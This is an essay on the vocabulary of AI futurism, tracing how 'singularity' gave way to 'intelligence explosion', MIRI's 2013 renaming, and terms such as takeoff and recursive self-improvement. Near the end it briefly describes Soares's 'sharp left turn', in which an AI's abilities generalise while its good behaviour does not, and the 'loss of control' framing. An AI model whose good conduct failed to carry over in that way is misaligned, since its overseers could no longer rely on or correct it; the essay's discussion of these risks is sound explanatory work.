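In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" partly because people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses", most of them irrelevant to his argument. The one related idea that interested him was an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence.

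A debate between the futurist George Dvorsky and the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, whom a magazine article had called a "Singularity skeptic", shows how changing the term can help. *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* begins with the two arguing about whether a Singularity is coming. Naam believed that people could in principle build smarter-than-human machines, but he associated the word "Singularity" with dividing by zero. He said that being twice as smart as a human does not suddenly let you make yourself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming it would, and he agreed to retire the term because it "describes what we don't know rather than what we do know".

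Dropping the word "Singularity" ended the argument about infinity, but Naam and Dvorsky still disagreed about a definite question, the returns on research. Naam doubted that AI could take off quickly, because he expected diminishing returns from extra computing power. Dvorsky was undecided about the speed, but thought an AI might not need enormous computing power to do serious damage.

Dvorsky's replacement term was not much more precise, though. He introduced "Intelligence Explosion" as another name for the Technological Singularity, and he described an exploding population of specialised expert systems, which might have self-improvement as only one of their goals. A growing number of capable machines could be very dangerous even if none of them designed a better one.

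### The comparison with religion

Bostrom's second reason was that "singularity" had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Millenarian movements expect a sudden transformation that will end the present age and begin a far better one. In Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, a dismissive name for the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds". The Rapture is the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Yudkowsky called the same dismissal "Apocalyptism" and summed it up as "geek religion".

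Before the Singularity Institute changed its name, the computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote on his blog that the Singularity was "an incoherent and, as the capitalization suggests, basically a religious idea". Yet he considered it "by no means off the wall" that computers could help make themselves smarter, and pointed out that they had been doing so since the first compilers and circuit-design programs. He accepted that growth might be faster than exponential for a time, but rejected the idea that this growth would continue without limit or lead to one all-encompassing intelligence.

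Szabo accepted a modest version of the feedback loop but rejected the Singularity. A writer who uses the word "Singularity" to discuss the loop drives away readers like him.

The religious tone began with the Singularity's own supporters. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky offered "Techno-Rapture" and "Final Dawn" as names for the last stage of the Singularity and declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction. Max More, who was sympathetic to much of this, wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that its appeal was a reason to examine it critically. The novelist David Brin still thought a singularity was very likely, but he placed the idea in a tradition of "techno-transcendentalism" that also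 included Marxism, eugenics and the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter.

Vinge applied the criticism to himself. He suspected that a hope had drawn him to the subject, the hope that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". Yudkowsky had argued in a comment that the Singularity was both good and almost inevitable. The comment moved Vinge, and he took this as a reason to be careful. He observed that the same combination had helped many ideologies spread, true or not.

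A claim's resemblance to religion is some evidence about why people might believe it too easily, whatever they call it, but not about what machines can do. Naam objected that people offered the Singularity as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty, and they could say the same about superintelligence. The change of name mainly makes it harder for readers to accept or dismiss the idea before hearing the argument.

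### A name for the mechanism

"Singularity" describes what the change might look like, either on a graph or to someone trying to see past it. "Intelligence explosion" suggests that the change is caused by intelligence producing more intelligence. A writer who uses the term in Good's sense has to explain how that would work, but does not have to show that history follows any particular curve.

Bostrom makes this point right after reviewing economic history. He describes Hanson's growth modes and agrees that an economy doubling every few weeks is hard to imagine without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. But he gives the pattern little weight and says the case for a revolution in machine intelligence "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

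His own figures show the difficulty of extrapolating from growth curves. He calculates that if the world economy keeps growing as it did over the previous fifty years, the world will be about 34 times richer by 2100. If growth instead jumps to the next of Hanson's modes and the economy doubles every two weeks, the same increase takes about ten weeks. The first forecast extends the latest period of growth and the second extends the historical sequence of jumps, and the record alone can't show which is right.

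The term "intelligence explosion" refers to a mechanism, so people can test more than a curve of technological progress. They can also ask whether an intelligence explosion will happen without asking when. Yudkowsky listed its date among the things that people would like to know but probably can't.

This advantage is limited. The argument that a loop could exist does not depend on historical trends such as Kurzweil's curves, but writers need some trend to estimate the loop's strength and argue that an intelligence explosion would happen fast. Yudkowsky drew on Moore's law, human evolution and the record of chess programs, and Davidson and colleagues used past research to estimate the return r.

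### The institute and the book

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. The immediate reason, according to MIRI (2013), was a deal made the month before, in which Singularity University, an education company Kurzweil had co-founded, acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

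The institute based its new name on what it called market research. Researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's work can change over time. The institute therefore wanted a name as general as the Santa Fe Institute or the Stanford AI Laboratory. It also thought "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" reflected its move toward technical research. Its mission, to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, did not change.

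Supporters welcomed the decision for their own reasons. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one wrote that the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning". Another said that when he mentioned the Singularity Institute in the pub, people who knew the word said, "ah, Kurzweil!" A third said that almost everyone he spoke to, including nearly every journalist, confused the institute with the university. In an earlier thread, *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, a supporter recalled a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute "out of hand because of its name". That supporter also advised against putting safety or friendliness in the new name, because newcomers would think of Hollywood films.

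The renaming shows that "Singularity" had become a burden for an organisation that wanted to attract researchers. It is weaker evidence that people preferred "intelligence explosion", since the institute could have used Good's phrase but chose a blander name. Someone in the earlier thread had proposed "The I.J. Good Institute", which another participant called "pretentious and barely relevant".

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, replaced the term more directly. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists a work of his called *Facing The Singularity*. He began publishing it online in 2011, and in 2013 it appeared as an e-book titled *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. In a comment, a reader quoted a sentence from one version that said "the 'Singularity'" would be the most important event in Earth's history, and asked whether it would really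 be more important than the origin of life. The 2013 description calls "the 'intelligence explosion'" the most important event in "our history".

*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is less careful in its definition than in its new title. It applies the phrase to machines surpassing human levels of intelligence and ability, which is the machine half of the transhuman-intelligence definition. Machines might surpass people without starting Good's loop, which concerns what they would do next. A writer who replaces the old term with the new one but leaves the rest of the sentence alone can easily carry over the old ambiguity.

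On *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, one reader objected to the change because the book was emotional, with a personal story at the beginning and a utopia at the end, and "intelligence explosion" had no emotional appeal. Other readers worried instead about the personal story. The preface described how Muehlhauser lost his Christian faith before he became interested in AI, and one reader feared that people would read it as "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!"

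### Writers who kept "singularity"

Many authors used the two terms interchangeably. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of an "'intelligence explosion' or 'technological singularity'" and defined both as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This definition doesn't specify a cause, so it would apply even if human engineers did all the work themselves. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm also joined the terms with "or" in the abstract of *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*.

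That chapter appeared in the collection Eden helped edit. Its contents, as listed in *The Singularity Hypothesis*, show that the vocabulary was still unsettled. One chapter argues that an intelligence explosion is probable, while another discusses the economic incentives of a business that might cause a technological singularity. The title probably needed the broader word to cover such different authors.

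Chalmers kept the word "singularity" but tried to restrict its meaning. He admitted that a rapid increase in speed and intelligence might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but found the name "not altogether inappropriate". He distinguished a loose sense from a very strict one, much like the two forms of the technological-asymptote definition. He chose a moderate sense for his own argument, meaning an intelligence explosion through Good's loop. His "singularity" therefore means much the same as Bostrom's "intelligence explosion".

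A stated definition works well for someone who reads the whole paper, but less well when other people quote the title or conclusion, because they will supply whichever meaning they already know. Bostrom's solution avoids this problem but gives up a much more widely recognised word.

Kurzweil had a stronger reason to keep "Singularity", because Good's phrase does not describe most of what Kurzweil predicts. A self-improving machine is only one way that technology could accelerate or people could merge with AI. When the institute changed its name, a supporter who disliked the word "Singularity" but agreed with much of what Kurzweil said asked for another "snappy term" for very big changes driven by exponential improvement in many technologies. "Intelligence explosion" does not fit that description, and can replace "Singularity" only for people who used the word to mean the self-improvement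 loop.

### What "intelligence explosion" suggests

Explosions are usually sudden, so the phrase seems to imply speed. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), predicts what he calls a slow takeoff. According to AISafety.info, he still considers an intelligence explosion "very likely", because self-improvement could begin gradually and become very fast later. People already use "explosion" for growth that isn't sudden when they speak of the population explosion, since the world's population took about forty years to double after 1960. But readers unfamiliar with this usage will probably imagine a sudden event.

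The phrase also suggests violence, so writers who chose it to escape the utopian associations of "Singularity" ended up with a term associated with disaster. The metaphor suits Bostrom's book, which is about danger. He hopes people will learn not only how to "set off" an intelligence explosion but also how to "make the detonation survivable". The loop itself is neither good nor bad, and Yudkowsky, who expected it to be fast, added a note that the outcome would depend on the AI's goals.

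The word "intelligence" is a more serious problem, because the phrase implies that intelligence is a single thing that can increase. Szabo argued that computers had surpassed people in one operation after another, beginning with arithmetic, and that each operation had its own period of rapid growth. He saw no such growth in intelligence as a whole. He also expected specialised machines to beat a general intelligence in the market, even if someone built one. If he is right, many particular abilities could explode without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that some narrower ability could explode instead. That preserves the feedback loop, but it could no longer simply be called an intelligence explosion.

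Even people who accept the idea of general intelligence have to decide how to measure it. Muehlhauser defined it roughly as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources used. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has funded research on AI risk, told Muehlhauser that he preferred to divide by the resources an agent starts with, because acquiring resources is one of the things an intelligent agent does. If an AI obtains ten times as many computers and gets ten times as much done, its intelligence is unchanged by Muehlhauser's measure but ten times higher by Tallinn's. Some of the growth that people call an intelligence explosion would therefore count as an increase in intelligence under one definition but not the other.

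Good's phrase also tends to leave out routes that don't involve a separate AI. One reader of *FAI FAQ draft* thought the usual story was wrong because people had not designed computers "on their own" for decades. The reader argued that people and machines already form a partnership in which the human share slowly shrinks, so growth would follow a different curve than if machines reached the human level and suddenly took off. Yudkowsky's 2007 version of the loop allows for such cases, since he imagined people with brain-computer interfaces designing better interfaces. But the later definitions begin with human-level AI, so a reader who knows only those would not think of enhanced people.

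### Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

AISafety.info reports that "singularity" is "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community". Its article gives no usage figures and is undated, though it discusses an expression that the researcher Nate Soares introduced in 2022. The article describes many terms besides Good's "intelligence explosion".

"Intelligence explosion" refers to a process and its outcome, and most readers also take it to imply a speed. Each of the other common terms covers only part of this, so a writer who uses one of them claims less.

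| Term | What it names | A case it covers that is not an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity (loose technological-asymptote definition) | A period of change too fast for people to follow | Emulations no smarter than people double the economy every few months |
| Takeoff | The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence | Human engineers make all the improvements themselves |
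| Recursive self-improvement | An AI system improving the system, or the successor, that makes the next improvement | Each gain is half as large as the last, and progress soon stalls |
| Superintelligence | An intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field | People build one slowly, over a century |

"Takeoff" is useful for arguments about speed because it does not specify a cause. According to AISafety.info, a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce a large enough leap in ability before self-improvement matters. "FOOM", associated with his long debate with Hanson, means roughly the same as "hard takeoff". Soares's "sharp left turn" refers to an AI that quickly learns to apply its abilities across many fields while its good behaviour fails to carry over. This need not involve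 self-improvement either.

But "takeoff" has also become ambiguous. "Slow" can mean that the takeoff lasts a long time, as in Vinge's soft takeoff, or that it happens without a sudden jump. Christiano used the second sense in a 2018 essay, where he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would involve growth averaging about 19 percent a year over those four years, roughly five times the recent rate.

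In 2025 and 2026 the choice of term depended a good deal on the writer's purpose. Researchers who model the loop kept "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill used it to distinguish three types, and Forethought used it in its paper on the dynamics. Anthropic wrote about "recursive self-improvement", and METR used the even plainer "AI R&D Acceleration" in the title of its assessment of the company. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which thirty countries backed, discussed the most extreme dangers under the heading "loss of control". That phrase refers to what people can still do about AI, not to how intelligent it is or how it became so. These are a few prominent documents, so they do not show how common each term was.

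"Recursive self-improvement" is a practical term for a laboratory because self-improvement comes in degrees. Altman and Bostrom could both say that an early form of it had begun without claiming that there had been an explosion. Good's term, "intelligence explosion," is harder to apply to a process that has just begun, because nobody can know whether the early gains will keep growing or shrink.

Executives addressing the public, such as Altman and Musk, kept the older word, "singularity," though Altman mixed it with the newer terms in his 2025 essay. In 2026, ABC News defined the word in terms of AI improving itself, which is close to the meaning that Yudkowsky had tried to separate from it in 2013.
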